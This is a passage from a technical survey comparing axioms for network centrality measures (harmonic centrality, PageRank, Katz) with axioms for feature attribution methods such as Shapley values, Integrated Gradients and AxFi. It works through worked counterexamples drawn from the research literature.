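The size axiom uses a clique and a separate cycle. If the size of either one is fixed, the nodes of the other must score higher once it is large enough.

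For the density axiom, the clique and the cycle have the same number of nodes, and a two-way edge joins a clique node x to a cycle node y. The axiom requires x to score higher than y. If the clique were replaced by a cycle of the same size, x and y would have to tie by symmetry. Adding edges to turn x's cycle into a clique makes x's neighbourhood denser and leaves y's number of neighbours unchanged.

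The third axiom, score monotonicity, requires that adding an edge to any graph raise the score of the node the edge points to.

Boldi and Vigna checked the seven measures above and four others. Lin's index rescales closeness by the square of the number of nodes that can reach x. Seeley's index is PageRank without the decay or the starting amounts. HITS and SALSA, which also come from web search, give high scores to pages that good lists of links point to.

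| Measure | Size | Density | Score monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | yes | yes | yes |
| Degree | only when the clique grows | yes | yes |
| Katz | only when the clique grows | yes | yes |
| PageRank | no | yes | yes |
| Eigenvector | only when the clique grows | yes | no |
| HITS | only when the clique grows | yes | no |
| Seeley | no | yes | no |
| SALSA | no | yes | no |
| Lin | only when the clique grows | no | no |
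| Betweenness | only when the cycle grows | no | no |
| Closeness | no | no | no |

Only harmonic centrality satisfies all three. In the size test, a clique node has harmonic centrality k − 1, and a cycle node has 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(p − 1). That sum grows without limit, so the cycle nodes score higher if the cycle is long enough. With starting amounts of 1, the Katz scores are 1/(1 − (k − 1)a) in the clique and 1/(1 − a) in the cycle, so lengthening the cycle doesn't change its nodes' scores. Under PageRank, all the nodes in both groups tie, whatever the sizes, because each node passes on one node's worth of importance and receives the same amount back.

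Closeness narrowly fails the density test. With four nodes on each side, the distances to x and the distances to y both add up to 13, so the two nodes tie. Harmonic centrality gives x about 5.08 and y about 4.33, because taking reciprocals makes near nodes count for more than far ones. Closeness also fails score monotonicity in a graph with three nodes. If only z points to y, the closeness of y is 1. Adding a link from x to y raises the sum of distances to 2 and lowers the closeness of y to 1/2.

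Harmonic centrality's advantage over degree, Katz and PageRank rests on the size axiom, the only one those three fail. Under harmonic centrality, a cycle needs 12 nodes to outrank a clique of 4, 84 to outrank a clique of 6, and 12,368 to outrank a clique of 11. Anyone who doubts that a large cycle should ever outrank a small clique can drop this axiom, which leaves four measures that satisfy the rest. Boldi and Vigna also have some evidence that doesn't depend on their axioms. They ranked web pages that matched search queries, using only the links among those pages, and found that harmonic centrality was a good signal of relevance.

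### Rank monotonicity in directed graphs

*Rank Monotonicity in Centrality Measures*, by Boldi, Luongo and Vigna, tests the same eleven measures for rank monotonicity. This property requires that after an edge from x to y is added, nodes that scored below y still score below it, and nodes that tied with y do not score above it. A strict version also requires the tied nodes to score below y, so a measure that gives every node the same score fails it.

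Most of the familiar measures do well in directed graphs, and harmonic centrality shows why. Any path that uses the new edge reaches y before continuing to other nodes. Suppose the edge cuts the distance from some node w to y from 5 to 2, and z lies one step beyond y. The distance from w to z was at most 6 and is now 3, so z is at most 3 steps closer to w, while y is exactly 3 steps closer. Harmonic centrality adds up the reciprocals of distances, so w's contribution to y's score rises by 1/2 − 1/5 = 0.3, while its contribution to z's rises by at most 1/3 − 1/6, or about 0.17. Summing these changes over all starting nodes shows that y gains more than any node it already tied or outranked.

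Boldi and colleagues prove the strict version for harmonic centrality and degree on all directed graphs, and for Katz and PageRank if every node has a non-zero score. Eigenvector centrality satisfies it on strongly connected graphs, in which a path leads from every node to every other. On these graphs, closeness satisfies only the ordinary version, because a new edge can shorten the distances to y and to a node tied with y by equal amounts.

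Betweenness fails even on strongly connected graphs. In one counterexample, a new edge from x to y creates a shortest path through x but none through y, so the score of x rises from 0 to 1/3 while the score of y stays at 0. That isn't necessarily a fault if the goal is to find junctions, because y hasn't become one.

### A new neighbour can lower a node's rank

An undirected edge is equivalent to two directed edges, one each way. Boldi, Furia and Vigna compare adding a directed edge to gaining a follower on Twitter, and adding an undirected edge to gaining a friend on Facebook. Their paper *Monotonicity in Undirected Networks* (2022) requires that neither node joined by a new undirected edge fall in rank relative to any other node. Closeness, harmonic centrality, betweenness, eigenvector centrality, Katz and PageRank all fail this test. Degree passes, and so does Seeley's index, but on a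 connected undirected graph Seeley's index is degree divided by twice the number of edges.

A smaller version of their graph for closeness shows what goes wrong. Six nodes form a path, A–B–C–D–E–F. Four more nodes connect only to A, and another five connect only to D. Adding an edge between A and F then closes the path into a ring. The table shows each node's total distance to the other fourteen nodes. Closeness is 1 divided by this total, so a lower total means higher closeness.

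| Node | Total distance before | Total distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 33 |
| B | 34 | 32 |
| C | 31 | 31 |
| D | 30 | 30 |
| E | 41 | 31 |
| F | 54 | 32 |

The new edge improves A's closeness, as score monotonicity requires, but A drops from fourth to sixth because E and F overtake it.

From A, the new edge shortens only two routes, the one to E from 4 steps to 2 and the one to F from 5 to 1, which saves 6 steps in total. From E, it saves 2 steps on the route to A and 2 on the route to each of A's four private neighbours, for a total of 10. A gets no similar saving from D's five private neighbours, which are still 4 steps away because the new route to D is no shorter than the old one. In a directed graph, an edge from F to A would have helped A without giving E its saving. The undirected edge also runs from A to F, and E benefits from that direction.

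With some measures, even a node's score can fall when it gains a link. *Spectral Rank Monotonicity on Undirected Networks* (Boldi, Furia and Vigna, 2022) gives a five-node example for eigenvector centrality. A hub has three neighbours, and one of these has a further neighbour. Joining the hub to that fifth node closes a triangle, and the hub's share of the total score falls from 0.307 to 0.299 because the other two corners of the triangle now reinforce each other and take a larger share. The hub still ranks first, so only score monotonicity fails.

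PageRank has a different problem, which arises when a node with many neighbours links to a node with few. The less connected node passes a large fraction of its score across the new edge and gets back only a small fraction of the other node's score. For any decay factor below 1, Boldi and colleagues can build a graph in which PageRank fails both monotonicity axioms. Once a connected graph is fixed, however, a decay factor close enough to 1 avoids the failure because PageRank then behaves like degree. Katz also behaves like degree, but when a is close to 0.

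*Monotonicity in Undirected Networks* constructs cases in which a new edge lowers the importance of the higher-ranked node it connects, and others in which it lowers the importance of the lower-ranked one. Choosing a node's new neighbors by rank therefore doesn't rule out a loss. Boldi and colleagues also found violations of monotonicity in a medium-sized real network.

That paper left open whether both ends could lose at once. *Score and rank semi-monotonicity for closeness, betweenness, and distance–decay centralities* (Boldi, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2024) defines a weaker requirement, semi-monotonicity, in which at least one end of the new edge must stay ahead of every node it was ahead of before. It proves that closeness, harmonic centrality and betweenness all satisfy this requirement. In the graph above, for example, F's total distance falls by 22, more than any other node's, so no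 node that F was ahead of in closeness can overtake it.

For harmonic centrality and betweenness, the proof divides the nodes by which end of the new edge they were nearer to before the change. No node gains more than the end on its own side (a node equally far from both belongs to both sides). Whichever end gains more therefore gains at least as much as every other node. In the example, E was nearer to F than to A, so it could gain more than A did. Closeness lacks this exact property and needs a separate argument. The theorems cover measures based on distances and shortest paths, but not eigenvector centrality, Katz or PageRank.

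### Copying importance or splitting it

The axioms so far rule out some measures but still allow several. Was and Skibski want sets of axioms that each allow exactly one, as Shapley's do. They study four measures in which a node's importance depends on the importance of the nodes pointing to it: eigenvector centrality, Katz centrality, PageRank and Katz prestige. Katz prestige is the same as Seeley's index, apart from scaling.

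Katz centrality and PageRank differ in how a node with several successors passes on its importance. Under Katz centrality, the node passes its full importance to each successor, while under PageRank it splits its importance among them. Both measures then apply the decay factor.

Dividing a page's score among its links can reverse a ranking. Suppose page X receives one link, from a page that links to nothing else, and page Y receives two links, each from a page with ten links. Every page starts with a score of 1, no page links to the linking pages, and a is 1/2. Katz centrality gives X a score of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and Y a score of 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2, so Y ranks higher. Under PageRank, X still scores 1.5, but each link to Y adds only 1/20, so Y scores 1.1 and ranks lower.

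Which rule is better depends on what moves through the network. Splitting makes sense for money, because money that goes to one recipient can't also go to another. Copying better describes a virus or a rumour, which can reach every neighbour in full.

### Seven axioms, five at a time

The axioms of Was and Skibski apply to directed graphs in which every node has a starting weight, b(x) in the formulas above, and every edge has a positive weight. All four measures satisfy the first three:

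- Locality: adding a separate graph, with no edges to or from the original one, changes no score in the original.
- Edge Deletion: removing an edge that starts at u changes no score except those of nodes reachable from u.
- Node Combination: when two nodes merge, the merged node's score is the sum of their scores and no other score changes. The merged node takes over all their edges, but each of the two nodes' outgoing edges first shrink in proportion to that node's share of their combined score. The axiom applies only when the two nodes and everything reachable from them have equal total outgoing weight.

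The next two concern changes to the weights around a single node, and each is true of two of the measures:

- Edge Multiplication: multiplying the weights of all of a node's outgoing edges by the same number changes no score.
- Edge Compensation: if a node's outgoing weights are x times larger, and its incoming weights and starting weight are x times smaller, its score is x times smaller and no other score changes. Edges from the node to itself keep their weight.

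The last two fix the scores in very simple graphs:

- Baseline: a node with no edges has a score equal to its starting weight.
- Cycle: in a cycle whose edges all have the same weight, every node's score is the average starting weight.

Each measure is the only one that satisfies its own set of five axioms, on the class of graphs for which it is defined.

| Measure | General axioms | Change around one node | Simple graph |
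|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector centrality | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Compensation | Cycle |
| Katz centrality | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Compensation | Baseline |
| Katz prestige | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Multiplication | Cycle |
| PageRank | Locality, Edge Deletion, Node Combination | Edge Multiplication | Baseline |

Katz centrality and PageRank differ by one axiom, which determines whether a page copies its importance along every link or splits it among them. If a page repeats its whole list of links a thousand times, splitting gives each destination the same total as before, while copying gives it a thousand times as much. PageRank satisfies Edge Multiplication, the axiom that requires the total to stay the same. This is a useful protection on the web, where links are easy to create.

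Edge Multiplication is less desirable in sport. Was and Skibski (2020), in *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank*, consider a graph of tennis matches with an edge from the loser of each match to the winner, which other researchers had used to look for the best player in history. Under Edge Multiplication, multiplying all the defeats of PageRank's top player by 1,000 changes no scores, so that player still ranks first despite now losing most often. A practical benefit of knowing the axioms is that this argument against PageRank requires no data about who the best player really was.

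### How a cycle determines the other scores

We can do part of the uniqueness proof by hand. Suppose A sends half of its outgoing weight to B and half to C, and B and C each send all of theirs back to A. The starting weights add up to 1, and we want to find the scores without using the formula for any particular measure.

In the four-node cycle A → B → A′ → C → A, where every edge has weight 1, the Cycle axiom gives each node a score of 1/4. Because A and A′ have equal scores, merging A′ into A halves the weight of each one's outgoing edge. In the merged graph, A has edges of weight 1/2 to B and C, which each have an edge of weight 1 back to A. Node Combination then gives A a score of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and leaves B and C with 1/4 each.

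Was and Skibski show that similar constructions work for any strongly connected graph whose nodes all have the same total outgoing weight, provided the ratios between edge weights are rational. A limiting argument covers irrational ratios. Eigenvector centrality and Katz prestige are equal on these graphs, so this part of the proof doesn't depend on whether nodes copy or split their importance. Edge Multiplication or Edge Compensation then extends the result to graphs with unequal outgoing weights, where the two measures can differ.

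This proof relies heavily on Node Combination, the axiom a critic would question first. The axiom suits measures in which importance comes from important predecessors, but harmonic centrality fails it. In the four-node cycle, every node has a harmonic centrality of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. After the merger, the axiom requires A to have about 3.67, but A's score is 2 because only two other nodes remain, each one step away. *Rank Monotonicity in Centrality Measures* objects more generally that axioms which single out one measure tend to be so specifically tailored that they mean little for centrality in general. Harmonic centrality satisfies one list of axioms and fails another because the lists are based on different assumptions about importance.

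Even a full set of five axioms doesn't always determine a ranking. The theorems identify Katz centrality and PageRank only up to the choice of the decay factor a. Suppose two nodes point to Y, and nothing points to either of them. One node points to Z, and three others point to that node. Every node starts with 1 and has at most one outgoing edge, so Katz centrality and PageRank give the same scores. Y scores 1 + 2a and Z scores 1 + a + 3a², so Z ranks higher whenever a is above 1/3. With a = 0.2, Y scores 1.4 and Z scores 1.32. With a = 0.85, Y scores 2.7 and Z scores about 4.02. The axioms hold in both cases, and the order depends on how much weight we give to influence from two steps away.

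## The view that a ranking must show which features can change the answer

On this view, people read a high score as a sign that changing the feature would change the output, so a ranking that doesn't support that inference is bad. For example, an applicant who sees "savings" at the top of the list of reasons for a refused loan will probably start saving. If more savings would leave the decision unchanged or make it worse, the list is misleading, however fairly it divided the model's output among the features. A feature's share of the output doesn't always support the inference. In the example of "not very good", the share of "good" was positive, yet deleting the word would have raised the model's score.

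Researchers also read scores this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers computed Shapley values for the eligibility rules. They concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. Anyone deciding which rules to drop from the next trial needs to predict the effect of dropping them, but Shapley values were never meant to predict the effect of a change.

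### Reading an attribution as a statistical test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user of an attribution method as running a hypothesis test. She has the attributions for one input and wants to know how the output changes when feature j moves by at most δ in either direction and the other features stay fixed. She compares two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. Her test can be any rule that turns the attributions into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. The rule can use their signs, their sizes or only their order, so the result also covers rankings.

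The test's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that she keeps it. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second hypothesis, that she rejects the first. Somebody who ignores the attributions and rejects at random with probability τ gets a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no test does better,

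specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

under four conditions:

- The attribution method is complete. The baseline may be a whole distribution of inputs, in which case the baseline output is the average over them.
- The method is linear, in a sense that concerns only models that are sums of separate functions of each feature. Each feature must then get the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.
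- The baseline distribution gives some probability to values of feature j that lie outside the neighbourhood of width δ on either side.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It has to include functions that behave in each of the two ways inside the neighbourhood and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP under the marginal convention are both complete and linear.

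To see how the proof works, suppose a lender's model depends only on income. The applicant's income is 5, the baseline is 8, and we ask about incomes between 4 and 6. Model A's score rises in a straight line from −1 at an income of 4 to 1 at an income of 6, then falls to 0 at 8. Model B's score is the negative of model A's. Under linearity and completeness, every other feature gets an attribution of 0, and income gets the output at 5 minus the output at 8, which is also 0 for both models. The attributions are identical, although a small rise in income helps the applicant under A and hurts under B. If the user's rule rejects with probability p when it gets these attributions, it does so for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p.

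The argument also works for attributions other than 0. If model A's line fell to −7 at the baseline, income would get an attribution of 7, and the model would behave exactly as before between 4 and 6. For any local behaviour and any desired attribution, the general proof changes the function outside the neighbourhood so that the average baseline output gives that attribution.

### What the theorem covers

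Popular methods satisfy both completeness and linearity, so the theorem does not show that the two conflict. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) point out in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that a contradiction arises if a single set of attributions has to be complete for every baseline at once, because the same sum would have to equal many different numbers. Linearity here is a property of the attribution method, and the models that cause the problem can be as simple as A and B. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is therefore inaccurate when it paraphrases the theorem as saying that linear models cannot capture complex ones.

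The result depends on how sharply the model can curve. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that for smooth models, any method that satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity gives each feature its gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the attributions, the model's greatest curvature limits the size of the remainder, which is zero for a linear model. Shares therefore describe local behaviour when the model is close to linear.

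The definitions of specificity and sensitivity are also strict, because they depend on the worst model in each group. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem can persist on average, even in a class of very simple models. Suppose f(x) = x² − x, and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 1/2. At x = 1, the output is 0 and the average baseline output is 1/2, so the attribution is −1/2, but the slope is +1. If we draw the coefficient of x² from a standard normal distribution, the attribution and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs about 29% of the time.

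Training might still favour models whose attributions are informative, so the researchers also tested real networks. They used five tabular datasets, covering subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, sampled 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They checked whether the attributions showed which direction of change raised the output, and whether they identified the features that the output was unusually sensitive to.

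SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. Every method was close to guessing on images, but the features were single pixels, which makes the task hard for any method. The tests also applied the same cut-off to the scores from all 20 examples, so they don't directly measure how useful the order within one example is.

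Both simpler methods use only the model's behavior near the input. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, since it measures the local slope and does not use the baseline. How small the changes must be depends on how quickly the model's slope can change.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on many altered inputs instead. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate, enough random alterations will eventually include one that matters. In their example, a watermark might appear on ten pixels of a picture. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect whether altering those pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, with a success rate above 90% and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Knowing the maximum rate of change does not make the attributions reliable,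 because the theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

### An irrelevant feature in first place

The theorem compares pairs of models. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva instead look for failures in single classifiers small enough that they can check every possible input.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) start from two kinds of explanation that come from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the prediction while the others stay fixed. Both sets must be minimal, so they contain no superfluous features.

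A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. Defining relevance with contrastive explanations would give the same relevant features. Fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction only if the set includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, since otherwise the free features could still change the prediction. The abductive explanations are the minimal sets that meet this condition. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

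*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four binary features. The classifier returns 1 if x₄ is 1 and exactly two of the other three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, because all three of the others are 1. Flipping any one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ changes the output to 1, so each of them is a contrastive explanation by itself. The only abductive explanation is all three together. x₄ is irrelevant because no minimal set of flips that changes the output includes it.

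To compute the Shapley values, let v(S) be the average output when the features in S are fixed at 1 and the rest are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. By symmetry, v(S) depends only on whether x₄ is fixed and how many of the other three features are.

| How many of x₁, x₂, x₃ are fixed | v with x₄ free | v with x₄ fixed | Contribution of x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
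| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x₄ is equally likely to arrive first, second, third or last, so its Shapley value is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The four attributions must add up to 0 − 3/16, so the other three features total −23/64, or about −0.12 each. x₄, the one irrelevant feature, therefore ranks first by both signed and absolute value.

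Shapley's dummy axiom does not prevent this, because x₄ matters for other inputs. At (1, 1, 0, 1), for example, flipping x₄ changes the output from 1 to 0. The score also reflects the fact that fixing x₄ at 1 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. But that describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, and the applicant wants to know what could change her own result.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such a classifier exists for every number of features from four up. It is less clear how often the problem occurs. Their lower bound guarantees only that an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at least 15 of the roughly 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five features. They describe their bounds as loose, and their earlier search through functions of three and four features found these problems to be fairly common.

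All of this concerns exact Shapley values, and the programs that approximate them can add errors. Huang and Marques-Silva compared feature rankings from the public SHAP program with rankings from exact values on 3,200 inputs to small classifiers. The two rankings matched completely for only 113 inputs.

### Changing one feature or several

A feature can count as relevant even if it matters only in combination with others, which not everyone will want. For example, a model might return x₂ when x₁ is 1, and x₃ when x₁ is 0. At (1, 1, 1), the output is 1. Changing x₁ alone has no effect, because x₂ and x₃ are equal. Changing x₁ and x₃ together changes the output to 0, so x₁ is relevant. But its Shapley value is 0, because its positive and negative contributions cancel.

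Huang and Marques-Silva count this as a failure. But 0 is the right score for x₁ if the question is what happens when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed, as in the tests of Bilodeau and colleagues. The two critiques therefore differ on what it means for a feature to be able to change the answer. The logical version allows joint changes and any value a feature can take, while the statistical one concerns a limited range around the input, so a ranking could pass one and fail the other.

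### AxFi scores

One way to repair the scores is to keep Shapley's formula but change the value function v. *The Explanation Game* (2025) bases v(S) on whether the features in S are sufficient for the prediction. If v(S) is 1 when they are and 0 when they aren't, the four-feature classifier becomes the unanimity game for x₁, x₂ and x₃, so each of them gets 1/3 and x₄ gets 0.

In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) find this too coarse, because it gives the same value to every set that fails to guarantee the prediction, even though one such set might rule out nearly all the ways of changing the answer and another might rule out none. Their AxFi ("adversarial examples-based feature importance") scores give these sets partial credit. An adversarial example here is an input that gets a different prediction from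 the original, where changing only some of the features that differ would not be enough to change the prediction. The features that differ always form a contrastive explanation.

Let w(Y) be the number of adversarial examples that belong to a contrastive explanation Y, and let n be the number of contrastive explanations. The value of S is the number of adversarial examples that fixing the features in S would rule out, divided by n. Shapley's formula then reduces to

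AxFi(j) = (1/n) Σ w(Y)/|Y|, summed over every contrastive explanation Y that contains j.

Fixing any one member of Y rules out all of Y's adversarial examples, so the members are interchangeable and share w(Y) equally. Additivity lets us treat each contrastive explanation separately and add up the results.

The paper's running example has three features and three contrastive explanations.

| Contrastive explanation | Adversarial examples | Share for each member, before dividing by n = 3 |
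|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 3} | 4 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1 |

Feature 1 gets (1/2 + 2)/3 = 5/6, feature 2 gets (1/2 + 1)/3 = 1/2, and feature 3 gets (2 + 1)/3 = 1. In the four-feature classifier, each of the three contrastive explanations contains one feature and has one adversarial example, so the scores are again 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

Huang and colleagues add three axioms to the usual ones:

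- Consistency with relevancy: a feature's score is non-zero exactly when the feature is relevant.
- CXp-minimal monotonicity (CXp stands for contrastive explanation): if every contrastive explanation that contains i also contains j, the score of i is no greater than the score of j.
- Independence from the model's output: renaming the outputs one for one, for instance calling the classes 5 and 9 instead of 0 and 1, leaves the scores unchanged.

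AxFi satisfies the first two properties, and it satisfies the third as long as the renaming doesn't change the counts of adversarial examples. The second property, like symmetric monotonicity, directly constrains the order of two features.

AxFi fails the counterpart of that second axiom that earlier work proposed for abductive explanations. Suppose the contrastive explanations are {1}, with one adversarial example, and {2, 3}, with five. Feature 1 gets 1/2 and the other two get 5/4 each. Feature 1 belongs to every abductive explanation and can change the answer by itself, yet it ranks last. AxFi counts the ways of changing the answer, so someone who wants the easiest way could reasonably prefer the opposite order. Counting also makes the scores depend on how finely the data divide a feature into values. The researchers' program reduces this dependence by using the proportion of altered inputs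 that change the prediction instead of their number.

The relevance axiom determines which features score zero but not how the others are ordered. Huang and colleagues compared the top five features under different scores on ten datasets, with 50 inputs from each. Their overlap measure gives most weight to the first places and is about 0.97 for identical lists. The average overlap between AxFi and SHAP ranked by absolute value ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 across datasets. They also compared AxFi with WFFA, which credits a feature for each abductive explanation it belongs to and gives more credit for smaller explanations. WFFA also satisfies the relevance axiom, but its average overlap with AxFi ranged from 0.08 to 0.79.

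These comparisons don't show which ranking would serve people better. AxFi also assumes that features are independent, and the number of contrastive explanations can grow exponentially. The scores are quick to compute for single decision trees, but for a tree ensemble trained on a vehicle dataset they took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP.

### Whether Shapley's formula is to blame

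A defender of Shapley values can reply that these failures come from the value function, because the formula only divides what that function supplies. The critics now agree that the value function alone is to blame, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) propose several replacements for it in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. Huang and Marques-Silva were more critical in their first paper, where they doubted that anyone could repair the definition and still compute it quickly for certain logical circuits.

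The reply works for the Boolean counterexamples. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model of two binary features that returns 1 whenever x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it returns 3/2 if x₂ is 1 and −1/2 if x₂ is 0. At (1, 1), only x₁ can change the output. When the value function is the average output, Shapley's formula gives 0 to x₁ and 1/4 to x₂. When the value function is instead 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, the formula gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

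The AxFi experiments also support the reply. Huang and colleagues computed a second version of AxFi with the Banzhaf index, which averages a feature's contributions over all sets instead of all orders. The top five features barely changed, with an average overlap of 0.95 or more on nine datasets and 0.83 on the tenth. This is partly because the two formulas give identical results for contrastive explanations with one or two members. Still, replacing the formula made far less difference than replacing the value function.

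However, switching between the three usual conventions for absent features does not correct the ranking in the four-feature classifier. Its features are independent, so the marginal and conditional conventions give the same scores. A fixed reference of (0, 0, 0, 0) gives x₄ a Shapley value of 1/4 and the others −1/12 each, so x₄ still ranks first even though it is irrelevant.

The repairs work because they stop dividing the output among the features. AxFi scores add up to a count of adversarial examples divided by n, so they don't show how many points an applicant lost because of her debts. No other value function can fully avoid this loss. Suppose a model returns its only feature, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. At an input of 1, the output equals the average output, so completeness requires a score of 0. The relevance axiom requires a nonzero score, because changing the feature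 changes the output. The same conflict arises with a fixed baseline whenever the baseline and the input have the same output.

That conflict also shows how well the reply works against Bilodeau and colleagues. The income example has only one feature to credit, so Shapley's formula has nothing to divide and cannot be at fault. The problem comes from comparing the output with a distant baseline, and other baselines don't help if some of their values lie outside the neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional convention to future work, but their theorem already covers it when the features are independent, because the conditional and marginal conventions are then the same.

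The theorem doesn't apply to AxFi, because AxFi scores don't add up to a difference in output, but the scores don't show how a feature must change to alter the decision. Suppose income can be low, medium or high, and a lender refuses an applicant with a medium income. One model approves only high incomes and another approves only low ones. Each has one contrastive explanation and one adversarial example, so income gets an AxFi score of 1 under both. The score correctly shows that income can change the decision, but the applicant would need someone to run the model on low and high incomes to find out whether she should earn more or less.

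## The view that no list of axioms is universal

A loan applicant may want to know why her score differs from the average applicant's, or what she could change to get the loan. Completeness suits the first question because it makes the attributions add up to the whole difference. For the second question, it can force a score of zero on the one feature that matters. On the fourth view, such conflicts are normal. An axiom can constrain a method only after someone has chosen the question, so researchers should state the question first and then choose axioms to suit it.

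Defenders of axioms sometimes reason this way too. Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness clearly desirable when people use a network's output as a number, for example to set insurance premiums, rather than only to pick the top label.

### One product and five choices

The axioms don't determine a ranking until the question is clear. For example, take the function x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) with a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), because only x₂ differs from that baseline. A baseline of (0, 1) gives (1, 0). Changing only the baseline can therefore make the two features tie or rank either one first.

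All of these results satisfy the axioms. The attributions always add up to 1, the difference in output, and symmetry requires a tie only when both features start from the same value. Each result is the correct answer to a different question. Suppose a lamp lights up if it is plugged in (x₁) and switched on (x₂). The plug and the switch both matter if we compare the lit lamp with one that is unplugged and switched off, but only the switch matters if we compare it with one that is plugged in and switched off.

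In their taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey list five choices that determine an attribution. They use the product to show the effect of changing the baseline or the meaning of absence, but each of the five choices can change the product's scores at (1, 1).

| Choice | What it settles | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Absent features are 0: (1/2, 1/2) | Absent features take values from data where x₁ is 1 in 3/4 of cases and x₂ in 1/4, independently: (5/32, 21/32) |
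| Reference | What the input is compared with | (0, 0): (1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0): (0, 1) |
| Path | The route from the baseline to the input | Straight line from (0, 0): (1/2, 1/2) | x₁ moves first, then x₂: (0, 1) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby | All four combinations of 0 and 1: (1/2, 1/2) | Only (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1): (1, 1) |
| Conservation rule | What the network passes back from its output, and how each unit divides it | A multiplication unit divides it equally: (1/2, 1/2) | The unit gives everything to x₂: (0, 1) |

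The perturbation distribution matters for methods such as LIME, whose scores are the slopes of a linear function fitted to the model's outputs on perturbed inputs. Conservation rules apply to methods that work backwards from the output through the network, keeping the total score the same at every layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes back the output itself, while DeepLIFT passes back its difference from the baseline output. Keeping the total constant doesn't determine how each unit should divide its share among its inputs, so these methods need further rules.

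Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju prove a related result in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They treat an explanation as a simple function that approximates the model near an input. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. Any explanation, however accurate in one neighbourhood of an input, has an error of at least d in some other neighbourhood of that input. To prove this, they find the input where the explanation's error is largest and stretch the neighbourhood in a straight line to include it.

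The linear function x₁ + x₂ − 1 approximates x₁·x₂ almost exactly near (1, 1), but it is off by 1 at (0, 0). The best linear function over the whole unit square has slopes of 1/2 and is never off by more than 1/4. So the slopes (1, 1) are right for small changes from (1, 1), but slopes of 1/2 are better for large ones. The best explanation is therefore undefined until we specify the range of changes.

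Some long-running disputes look different once researchers state the question they are trying to answer. Sarpong and Commey describe researchers who recommend the marginal convention for almost every purpose because they think the conditional one conflates association with causation. Others prefer the conditional convention for risk management, to avoid unrealistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey consider the marginal convention natural for debugging a model and the conditional one for measuring what a feature predicts in the observed data.

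They also propose that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. This is a useful warning against comparing arbitrary heatmaps, but it is too strong. In a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, changing the baseline of x₁ would not affect the attribution of x₂. For x₁·x₂, the same change raises the attribution of x₂ from 1/2 to 1, which shows that the features interact. A difference between two baselines can therefore be evidence about the model if we know both baselines.

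### Why three axioms lead back to the gradient

A defender of axioms could accept all of this and still want a few that apply to every question. Completeness, dummy and linearity are obvious candidates. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that even these are too restrictive, because for smooth models they push every method towards the same scores: the gradient times the distance from the baseline, or "gradient times input" when the baseline is zero. (They use the name "sensitivity" for the dummy axiom.)

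The argument starts with a function of one feature. By the dummy axiom, every other feature gets zero, so by completeness this feature gets the whole difference in output. Next, we write a smooth model f as its linear approximation at the input x plus a remainder R. The linear part is a constant plus one term for each feature, and the first step determines the attributions for all of these. Linearity then gives

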